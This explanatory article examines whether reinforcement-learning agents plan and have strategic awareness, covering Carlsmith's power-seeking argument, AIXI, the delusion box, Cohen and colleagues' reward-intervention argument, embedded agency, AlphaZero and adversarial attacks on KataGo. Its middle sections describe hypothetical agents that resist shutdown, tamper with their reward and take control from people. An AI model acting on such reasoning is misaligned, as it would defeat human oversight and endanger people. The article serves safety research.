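# Planning and strategic awareness in deep reinforcement-learning agents

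## What planning and strategic awareness mean, and how reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely in future. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that training changes little by little. Since the mid-2010s, the method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, chess and other games, often with play that looks far-sighted. One argument about the dangers of advanced AI concerns systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them, so it matters to that argument how far these programs really look ahead and how much they know about the world.

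*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives one careful version of the argument. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system that lacks one of these properties falls outside the argument, whatever other harm it may do. The argument has six steps, all set before 2070: (1) building APS systems becomes possible and affordable; (2) people have strong incentives to build them, mainly because they are so useful; (3) APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth; (5) this adds up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity;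 and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps hold at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal might have reason to acquire them. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. The argument applies only to a system that chooses actions based on their predicted consequences and whose model of the world includes these kinds of power. A thermostat would hold its temperature more reliably if it controlled the electricity grid, but that is no reason to expect it to seek control, because no part of it predicts what that control would do.

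A system has advanced capability if it beats the best humans at work that confers real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking or persuasion. Superhuman play at Go does not qualify, but a game-playing program might conceivably have the other two properties.

Agentic planning means making and executing plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's central example is ordinary human deliberation, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. In his account, the traveller has a model that links actions to outcomes, and chooses the actions whose outcomes score well by some set of criteria. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove also has a good outcome, but it is closer to a reflex because the person doesn't consult a model first.

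People disagree about whether humans really use a model to choose actions for their outcomes, let alone run something like a formal algorithm. Carlsmith avoids this dispute by counting a system as an agentic planner if its workings are "close enough" to this process that the same predictions about its behaviour hold. He puts no constraint on the algorithm or on how the system stores its knowledge.

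The standard does not require many of the traits people associate with dangerous AI. The system need not contain an explicit objective function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. It also need not behave like the expected-utility maximizer of economics textbooks, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. Its goals may be short-term and may change from one situation to the next. Its planning may be episodic, meaning that it plans only when given a task and has no goals in between. A system that has stopped learning, or that can only answer questions, can still count. A game-playing agent can therefore meet the standard even though it typically has no goals once the game is over.

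A language model can write an excellent business plan on request without choosing its words for their effects, so producing a plan does not by itself count as planning in this sense. In a 2025 essay that revisits the framework, Carlsmith made this a separate condition. Besides being able to plan, the system has to be acting on a plan in the case at hand, which people often are not. He judged that AI agents at the time already met the planning conditions "at least in weak forms".

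In 2021, Carlsmith counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an agentic planner, along with its successors AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, and MuZero, which also learns its own model of the game. He also included various self-driving cars, as he understood them at the time. He excluded thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill. A forest fire brings about a certain kind of outcome quite reliably, but nothing in it comes close to planning. He was unsure about AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he could not tell whether it comes close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting in light of them.

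The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has been less hesitant. Its 2025 article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists AlphaStar, MuZero and Cicero, Meta's player of the negotiation game Diplomacy, among systems that already make and carry out plans. Carlsmith held back because his impression was that people have a poor record when they argue that humans use some ability for a task and that a machine will therefore need it too. StarCraft was one of his examples. A program's success at StarCraft does not show that the game requires high-level planning, even if one might have expected it to.

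A planner has strategic awareness when the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and Carlsmith offers two questions as a rough gauge. One asks what difference extra computing power would make to the system, and the other asks how an attempt to keep people from switching it off would turn out. A strategically aware planner makes its plans with a model that would let it answer both about as well as a person can.

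AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. In Carlsmith's view, self-driving cars lack it too, because a route map and short-range traffic forecasts are not enough. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 might learn a broad enough picture of the world from its training text, but it would also have to use that picture to make plans. In April 2021, Carlsmith judged that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, though he could imagine multi-agent reinforcement learning as one route to systems that have both.

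The two gauge questions require rather different knowledge. The one about computing power concerns a resource and its uses. The one about being turned off requires a model that includes the system itself, as something that can be switched off, and the people who might do it. This second kind of knowledge is close to situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses alongside Carlsmith's condition and describes as a system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in deployment. A system can have one kind of knowledge without the other. For example, a program could have a single reliable signal that distinguishes training from deployment but no information about what computing power is good for.

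### Reinforcement learning in a small game

A program can learn noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by playing one game after another. Each game is an episode. On each of its turns, the program receives an observation (the contents of the nine squares) and chooses an action (a free square to mark). When the game ends, it receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw. It gets no separate feedback on which moves were good. The program's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and training is meant to improve it.

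One simple learner keeps a table with an entry for every position, and the entry estimates the chance of winning from there. An estimate of this kind, of how much reward will follow from a given situation, is a value function. Won positions stand at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all the rest start at 0.5, which is only a guess. As a game goes on, the program nudges the entry for each position it has left on the board towards the entry for the one it reaches next:

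V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ the later one, V the table entry, and α a small step size, say 0.1. If the program wins, the entry for the position before the winning move goes from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. When a later game passes through that position, the entry one step further back goes from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, wins and losses affect entries further and further back towards the opening. At each turn the program usually picks the move that leads to the highest entry, but occasionally it picks a random one, since otherwise it would never correct its estimates of moves it had underrated at the start.

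The opponent may be a person, a fixed program, or a copy or earlier version of the learner. Training against copies is called self-play, and it is useful because the opponent improves along with the learner. Chess and Go have far too many positions for a table, so a neural network replaces it. The network takes a position as input and outputs an estimated value, a probability for each possible move, or both. Nearly every position in a real game will be new to the network, so it has to generalize from similar positions in its training.

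Even the table learner comes to mark squares that threaten two lines at once, so that the opponent can block only one. It chooses such a square because games that went through the resulting position tended to end in wins, and it never considers the opponent's reply. Someone who saw only the moves might well conclude that the program thinks ahead.

An environment model is anything that predicts what will follow from an action. Programmers can supply one, for instance by writing in the rules of the game, or the program can learn one from experience. A program with an explicit environment model is model-based, and a program without one is model-free. The table learner is nearly model-free, since it has no model of its opponent, but it can tell what the board will look like after its own move. A strictly model-free version would keep an entry for each pair of position and move. These labels describe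 what the programmers built, not what training may have produced inside a network.

### Tree search, amortized planning and learned planning

A program with an environment model can search ahead, which the table learner never does. From the current position, it tries each of its moves in the model, then each possible reply, then each of its answers to those replies, and compares the positions at the ends of the branches. This is tree search, the simplest form of decision-time planning, which means choosing the current action by working out and comparing the consequences of possible future ones. Noughts and crosses allows at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders of play, and a computer can go through them all. In chess a player has roughly 30 legal moves at a time, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means considering about 729 million sequences.

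Monte Carlo tree search, the usual form in this field, avoids the problem by sampling. In each round, the program follows the branches that have done best so far, while sometimes trying ones it has barely explored, until it reaches the edge of the tree it has built. It adds a new position there and estimates how good it is. The basic version does this by quickly playing the game out to the end. The program then uses the result to update the averages along the branch. When time runs out, it plays the move best supported by the accumulated results. After the opponent moves, it searches again from the new position.

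An agent can also rely on looking ahead that was done before the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to evaluate positions from ten million human games, then trained neural networks to predict those evaluations. A trained network scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without running a search program. The planning is called "amortized", a term from accounting, because the search is done once, for training, and the weights store its results for every later game.

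Training may also produce a search-like computation inside the network that nobody wrote. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such learned planning in a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They needed a definition of planning that did not presuppose an explicit model, so they required that the agent form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They concluded that their agent meets all three conditions. They had to look inside the network to establish this, because an agent might play long puzzles well, and even improve with more computing time, through some mechanism other than internal plans.

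Tree search easily passes Carlsmith's "close enough" test, and learned planning passes once someone has shown that it occurs. Amortized planning is harder to classify, because predicted consequences shaped the network's weights but the network may predict very little when it acts. Whether that is close enough depends on whether the network behaves as we would predict a planner to behave, and those predictions can fail when something changes. If the rules of noughts and crosses changed so that three in a row loses, a program that searches every branch to the end of the game would play correctly as soon as someone edited the rule in its model. But a network that stores the results of old searches would keep completing lines, as the table learner would, until further training changed its weights. We could predict that all of these programs would do whatever leads to a win in the old game, but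 in the new game that prediction holds only for the program that searches. Ordinary matches seldom reveal this difference, so a system such as AlphaStar is hard to judge from its play.

### Four questions for any learner

Other writers draw the line around dangerous agents elsewhere, but Carlsmith's definitions have the merit of telling an investigator what to look for. For a reinforcement learner they come down to four questions:

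1. Does it choose its actions by their predicted consequences?
2. What does its model of the world cover?
3. Does that model include the system itself and the people who run it?
4. Does anything it knows about power enter its plans?

The first question is whether an agent does agentic planning. If its code includes a search program, we can tell immediately that it does. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the network's internal activity or from tests in unfamiliar situations.

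The other three together make up strategic awareness. A program that plays noughts and crosses by tree search has a perfect model of the game, but the model covers only the nine squares of the board. The program appears in the model, in a sense, as the player whose turn it is, but the model doesn't include the computer it runs on or the person who can close the window.

The last question needs care with the word "power", since many games have their own version of it. In StarCraft, territory and armies are useful for almost any plan, so a good player will gather them, but they give the player no power over people or the real world. A system can also know about real power without using that knowledge. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith therefore lists a separate condition that the system's search over plans includes plans for gaining power in ways its designers did not intend. He compares a system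 that doesn't meet this condition to an employee who knows what money is good for but has never considered embezzling from the company.

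## AIXI: the idealised learner in the early risk arguments

Before deep reinforcement learning produced programs to examine, arguments about dangerous AI mostly concerned an ideal agent that learns how the whole world works and then does whatever will bring it the most reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical form of that ideal, in 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he described it at length and argued that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. No computer can run AIXI, but it is a useful first case because it plans perfectly, with an extremely broad model of the world, but cannot represent itself as part of that world.

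### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step k, AIXI outputs an action aₖ, and the environment then returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, until some last step m. AIXI doesn't know at the start what the environment is. The only assumption is that a computer program could generate the environment, possibly with some randomness.

AIXI considers every program that takes its actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Each program q is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to those actions. Its initial weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses start with much more weight than complicated ones. AIXI learns by discarding any program whose output disagrees with what has happened, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

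It chooses each action by this rule:

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ

where ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The braces show what each operation ranges over. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition on the second line selects the programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly those observations and rewards. Their combined weight, ξ, measures how plausible that whole sequence is, and the first line multiplies it by the reward still to come. Each Σ sums over the observations and rewards the environment might send at that step. Each max takes the value of the best action at that step, given what AIXI would have seen by then, and the argmax at the front returns the action itself. In effect, AIXI runs a tree search through every possible future, using every program that fits the past as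 its environment model.

Suppose that only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13. AIXI weights them 8 to 1, so the shorter has probability 8/9. Both predict that pressing a left button earns 1. The shorter predicts that a right button always earns 0, and the longer that it always earns 5. With one step to go, the right button earns 5/9 on average, which is less than 1, so AIXI presses left. With three steps to go, it tries the right button first. It has a 1/9 chance of earning 15 in total, and otherwise it switches to the left button and earns 2. That averages about 3.4, compared with a certain 3 from pressing left every time. AIXI's rule has no separate term for curiosity, but it still leads AIXI to experiment when enough steps remain to use the result.

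Even AIXI cannot do well in every environment. In Hutter's example, the first action leads either to heaven (a reward of 1 for ever) or to hell (a reward of 0 for ever), and the agent cannot tell in advance which action leads where. Whichever action it picks, there is a possible environment in which that action leads to hell. Hutter shows a weaker result, that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

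Calculating ξ exactly would require knowing what infinitely many programs output. Some of them run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such cases. A computer could estimate ξ by running more programs for longer, but there would be no way to tell how far the estimate was from the true value. Hutter also describes a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only policies at most l bits long that take at most time t per action. By Hutter's measure, it outperforms every other agent within those limits, but its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l, and 2^l is about 10^30 when l is only 100.

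### Maximizers and the delusion box

Carlsmith was careful not to assume that a dangerous system maximizes utility, but earlier arguments relied on that assumption. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) begins with a robot built to play chess. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Being switched off would stop it from playing chess, and more resources could help it play better. The argument assumes an agent of the same general kind as the one Hutter's equation describes, though it doesn't use the equation itself. The agent's model of the world must be broad enough to include its own off switch. A chess program that searches only board positions has no such model.

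Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed this into a general thesis of instrumental convergence and described an ideal agent much like AIXI, which gives simpler worlds a higher initial probability. Bostrom also considered an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal. Such an agent might not leave everyone alone, because it could still use more resources to protect the signal or make it last longer.

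According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau formalised this idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by placing a programmable device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, one that acts on the world and one that sets how the box alters the next observation. Because the reward is part of the observation, a reward learner can set the box to output the maximum reward whatever happens in the world.

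Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. On a scale where the maximum reward is 1, using the box has an expected reward of at least P, and ignoring it has an expected reward of at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better whenever P > 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is half the maximum reward, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

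An agent whose goal is to see a certain pattern of observations also uses the box. So does one that earns reward for correct predictions, since it can have the box output something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it creates itself.

Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton" that always does the same thing. With the delusion box available, an optimal reward learner gets full reward exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The argument covers a special case with an agent that already knows its environment, but it shows why an agent that has taken over its own reward may still resist being switched off.

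Any agent whose utility depends only on its inputs has an incentive to use the delusion box. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead. If the agent values people's health as its model represents it, a false report that everyone is well gains it nothing. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent without one would have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* considers an agent that can change the function that calculates its reward. The proposed agent scores every plan with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards.

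### The reward-intervention argument

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that an agent cannot tell from its observations whether reward is information about how good the world is or is itself the goal. They imagine a magic box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's observations fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number the box displays and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If the reward goes to 1, the second hypothesis is right, and the agent has learned that it can get reward without improving the world.

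The argument from there to catastrophe rests on six premises, which in outline are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. When it plans under uncertainty, it understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true.
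5. With a rich enough range of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four premises give the agent a reason to test whether it can control the reward directly. The last two imply that it can then take control and stop people from taking it back. Some chance of interruption always remains, and the agent can reduce it by using more energy and building better defences. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent outcompetes people for energy until they have none left for growing food.

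In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how often the premises would fail, deliberately leaning towards optimism. The estimates assume that at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid the premises. Cohen gave a 40% chance that the second premise fails for at least 40% of these agents, a 25% chance that the third fails for at least 35%, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30%. From these estimates, the chance that every agent violates at least one premise was 10%. After adding the chances that laws or other interventions stop such agents, or that nobody builds them carelessly, Cohen put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 61%.

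These numbers are personal judgements, and the premises are easier to assess one design at a time. A program confined to a board game violates the first and fifth premises, because it forms no hypotheses about the machinery that delivers its reward and its only actions are moves. An agent with a robot body or an internet connection can do far more. The third premise is the hardest to judge from AIXI, because AIXI's bias comes entirely from program length, whereas a neural network's depends on its architecture and training. Cohen and colleagues discuss possible ways to avoid the argument's conclusion, though they have concerns about each. One is myopia, in which the agent counts only near-term reward. In the example with two buttons, an agent that looked only one step ahead would never try the right button, and it would have as little reason to experiment with a camera. A related 2024 proposal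 therefore sought to regulate long-term planning.

### An agent outside its own world

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two separate machines that exchange symbols but cannot read each other's working memory. AIXI's hypotheses all describe the environment, and in each of them the agent's actions are inputs from outside. AIXI could not add itself to these hypotheses, because they are all computable programs and AIXI is incomputable.

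Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never has to think about himself, because nothing on the screen can change how he thinks. A real AI system is in the position of their other character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is also made of the same materials, so events in it can damage or alter her.

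The best-known illustration of the difference is the anvil problem, the question of whether AIXI, given a robot body, would drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its memory chips. But, as Rob Bensinger explains in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), none of its hypotheses can represent its memories and future choices as depending on those chips. A character in Bensinger's essay proposes lowering the reward whenever AIXI lifts the anvil or goes near a volcano. AIXI could generalize to other heavy or hot things, but it would know only that they lower reward, which is a poor guide to a new kind of danger. Part of the problem is common to all learners, since any of them may make a fatal mistake before it has evidence of the danger, as in Hutter's heaven and hell example.

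Simply adding the agent to its own model creates new problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, it can't value the $10 option in the usual way. It would have to divide the probability of taking the $10 and getting some result by the probability of taking the $10, and both are zero. They also show that an agent that searches for proofs about its actions can prove that if it takes the $10, it will get $0. It therefore takes the $5, which makes the proved statement true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true.

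The most direct of several formal repairs is to have the agent predict its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that if an adversary chooses the actions, this agent's predictions can fail even in a world that merely copies each action back to it. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one solves this for worlds without randomness. Whether the predictions would also fail if the agent chose its own actions remains open.

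Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that uses reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle, and it answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. If the agent and the programs in its hypotheses can both consult a reflective oracle, the hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agent.

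Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues built on this work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent can use what it learns about itself to model others. They consider two copies of the agent in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defection is the rational choice in standard game theory, but their agent can treat its own choice to cooperate as evidence that its copy will do the same, and so cooperate. Both repairs still require unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter note that it is unclear how the reflective version of AIXI would treat improvements to itself.

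### Do trained agents pursue reward?

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a neural network on reward need not produce a reward optimizer. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

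One simple training rule, known as REINFORCE, shows why:

θ ← θ + α R ∇log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights, α is a small step size, and R is the reward that followed action a in situation s. π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that action, and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that makes it more likely. AIXI uses reward to compare plans, whereas this rule uses it to set how far training changes the weights. The policy itself may never receive reward as an input or predict it. A network rewarded for reaching a coin might learn to seek coins, or just to move right if the coins were always on the right.

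Cohen replies that a policy cannot be very good at getting reward in general without trying to get it. For example, to do well across a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times, an agent must work out what produces reward in each new game and then do that. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to consider it elsewhere too. The argument is persuasive for agents that must adapt quickly, but considering the computer that records the score goes further than working out what raises the score within a game.

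The two sides also disagree about whether people are a good guide to what a pure reward learner would do. Cohen takes Turner's side to be arguing that the brain learns by reinforcement, yet people don't spend their lives pursuing hits of dopamine. Cohen answers that people are a poor guide because they also have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that don't come from reinforcement.

A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. The essay therefore doesn't cover an agent that searches through a model for the plan with the highest predicted reward, since that agent's code makes predicted reward the target. Even then, predicted reward may differ from the actual reward signal. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues that nobody can write down a utility function for a complex real-world goal, so real agents will have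 to learn one. They would then pursue whatever the learned function scores highly, even where it is wrong. An agent that models only a game board can also plan to maximise predicted reward without considering the machinery that delivers the reward.

### AIXI and the four questions

AIXI clearly plans, because it chooses every action by its predicted consequences. As for strategic awareness, its model can cover any world that a program could generate, but it begins with no facts about ours and would have to learn them from observation.

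The third question needs a separate answer for AIXI's own computation. AIXI's hypotheses can include the people who run it, what they want and how they decide on its rewards. The hypotheses can also include its robot body and the building it stands in, but not its own computation as something that happens in that building. Given the right evidence, AIXI could predict that its rewards would stop after someone pulled a certain plug, but not that pulling the plug would stop it from choosing actions.

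AIXI would seek forms of power such as money, machines or influence over people whenever its model predicted that they would increase its total reward. It is an odd case for Carlsmith's question about computing power, because it already has unlimited computation for its own planning. It could value computers as tools for affecting the world, but more hardware could not improve its planning.

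## AlphaZero: tree search with the rules given

AlphaZero shows how strong a planner can become without any strategic awareness. It plays chess far better than any person, and anyone can check its code to see how it plans, but its model covers only the board. Omohundro's imaginary chess robot, by contrast, would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because its model of the world includes the switch.

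AlphaZero descends from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which learned first from human experts' games and then from self-play. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and began with random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, which applies nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each game.

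### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a program that runs Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position as input. It outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). To choose a move, the program runs hundreds or thousands of simulations, and each simulation has three steps:

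1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each turn until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. It runs the network on that position and stores the resulting probabilities and value. If the game is over there, it uses the actual result instead.
3. It goes back along the path, adds one visit to the count of each move on it, and updates each move's average value.

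The single run of the network in the second step replaces the quick playout of basic Monte Carlo tree search.

The score in the first step is:

score = Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, from the point of view of the player making it. P is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. A move scores well if it has led to good positions, or if the network gave it a high probability and the search has rarely visited it.

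Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 visits, 80 to move A and 20 to move B. Move A has Q = 0.50 and P = 0.6, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.574. Move B has Q = 0.45 and P = 0.3, so it scores 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.593. The program explores B next, although A has done better so far. If the new position is nearly even, with a value of 0.03, B's average drops to 0.43 and its score to 0.567, and the program goes back to A.

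When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which is A in this example. The visit count is more reliable than the average value because one or two mistaken estimates can give a move with few visits a high average.

The search uses the same network and rule for the opponent's turns as for AlphaZero's own, so it models every opponent as evaluating positions the way AlphaZero does.

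### Training the network on its own searches

The network starts with random weights, so its first probabilities and values are useless. The search is still slightly better than the network alone, because some of its branches end in wins or losses. Repeatedly training the network to imitate the search turns this small advantage into a large one.

In self-play, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move and picks moves for both sides in proportion to their visits. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the current position, so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly. For each position, the program saves the search's visit proportions, π, and the final result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity, where p and v are the network's probabilities and value:

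loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong result. The second, a sum over all the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's proportions. The third discourages large weights, which helps the network generalize.

In the example above, the network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3, and the search spent 80% of its visits on A and 20% on B. Training moves the network's probabilities for that position towards 0.8 and 0.2. The next search starts with better guesses, so it spends fewer visits on bad moves and produces better training targets. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself this way, which took about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

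AlphaZero therefore combines decision-time planning with amortized planning.

### How much the search adds

Silver and colleagues measured how much weaker AlphaGo Zero is without search. They had the network play alone, always choosing the move to which it gave the highest probability, and compared players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The full system, with five seconds per move, was rated 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, the network would win about one in 200,000 games against the full system. The gap understates the importance of search, because the network had also learned its moves from searches.

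The quality of the search matters more than its size. Stockfish, the leading chess engine of the time, examined about 70 million positions per second, and AlphaZero about 80 thousand. DeepMind (2018) later put the figures at roughly 60 million and 60 thousand. Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that people had designed and tuned, whereas AlphaZero's network directed the search towards a few promising lines. In their first match, of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost six, according to Scientific American. The chess site chess24 reported that AlphaZero still won when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, but lost when given a thirtieth.

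### What the network represents

AlphaZero's designers wrote its search, so they know how it works, but the network learned its chess knowledge through training. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in the network using probes, which are simple statistical models trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The concepts ranged from having both bishops to Stockfish's overall score for a position, and the researchers tested each one at every layer and at many stages of training.

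Many concepts were absent from the network at first and became easy to read as training went on. From the tenth of the network's 20 layers, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Early in training, the network's value estimates depended mostly on the number and type of pieces. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important later.

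Some of the results suggest that the network itself looks ahead a little. A probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with greater accuracy in later layers. McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the probe overrated White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for such captures, because its search will find them, but AlphaZero's network apparently does account for them.

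This evidence falls well short of showing learned planning. A probe can show that the network contains information without showing that the network uses it, and the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. McGrath and colleagues found signs that the network looks one move ahead, but they didn't show that it compares alternative plans.

AlphaZero may also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for them in patterns of network activity that distinguish the lines AlphaZero's search preferred from those it rejected. They kept concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. They gave chess puzzles based on these concepts to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. After studying AlphaZero's solutions,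 all four did better on new puzzles. Four players are too few to show how much the concepts helped, but the result suggests that the network contains chess knowledge that even experts can learn from.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a freely available Go program that combines self-play and tree search much as AlphaZero does, and it is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to exploit it. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and when the attacker's search reached one of KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The attacker's search therefore modeled its actual opponent, whereas KataGo's search assumed the attacker would play like KataGo.

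The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, but it worked only when KataGo did little or no search. After the researchers blocked it, a new attacker learned the cyclic attack, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The attacker won all 1,000 test games against KataGo without search and 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move. At ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

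The attacker plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He or she even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it lost the ring.

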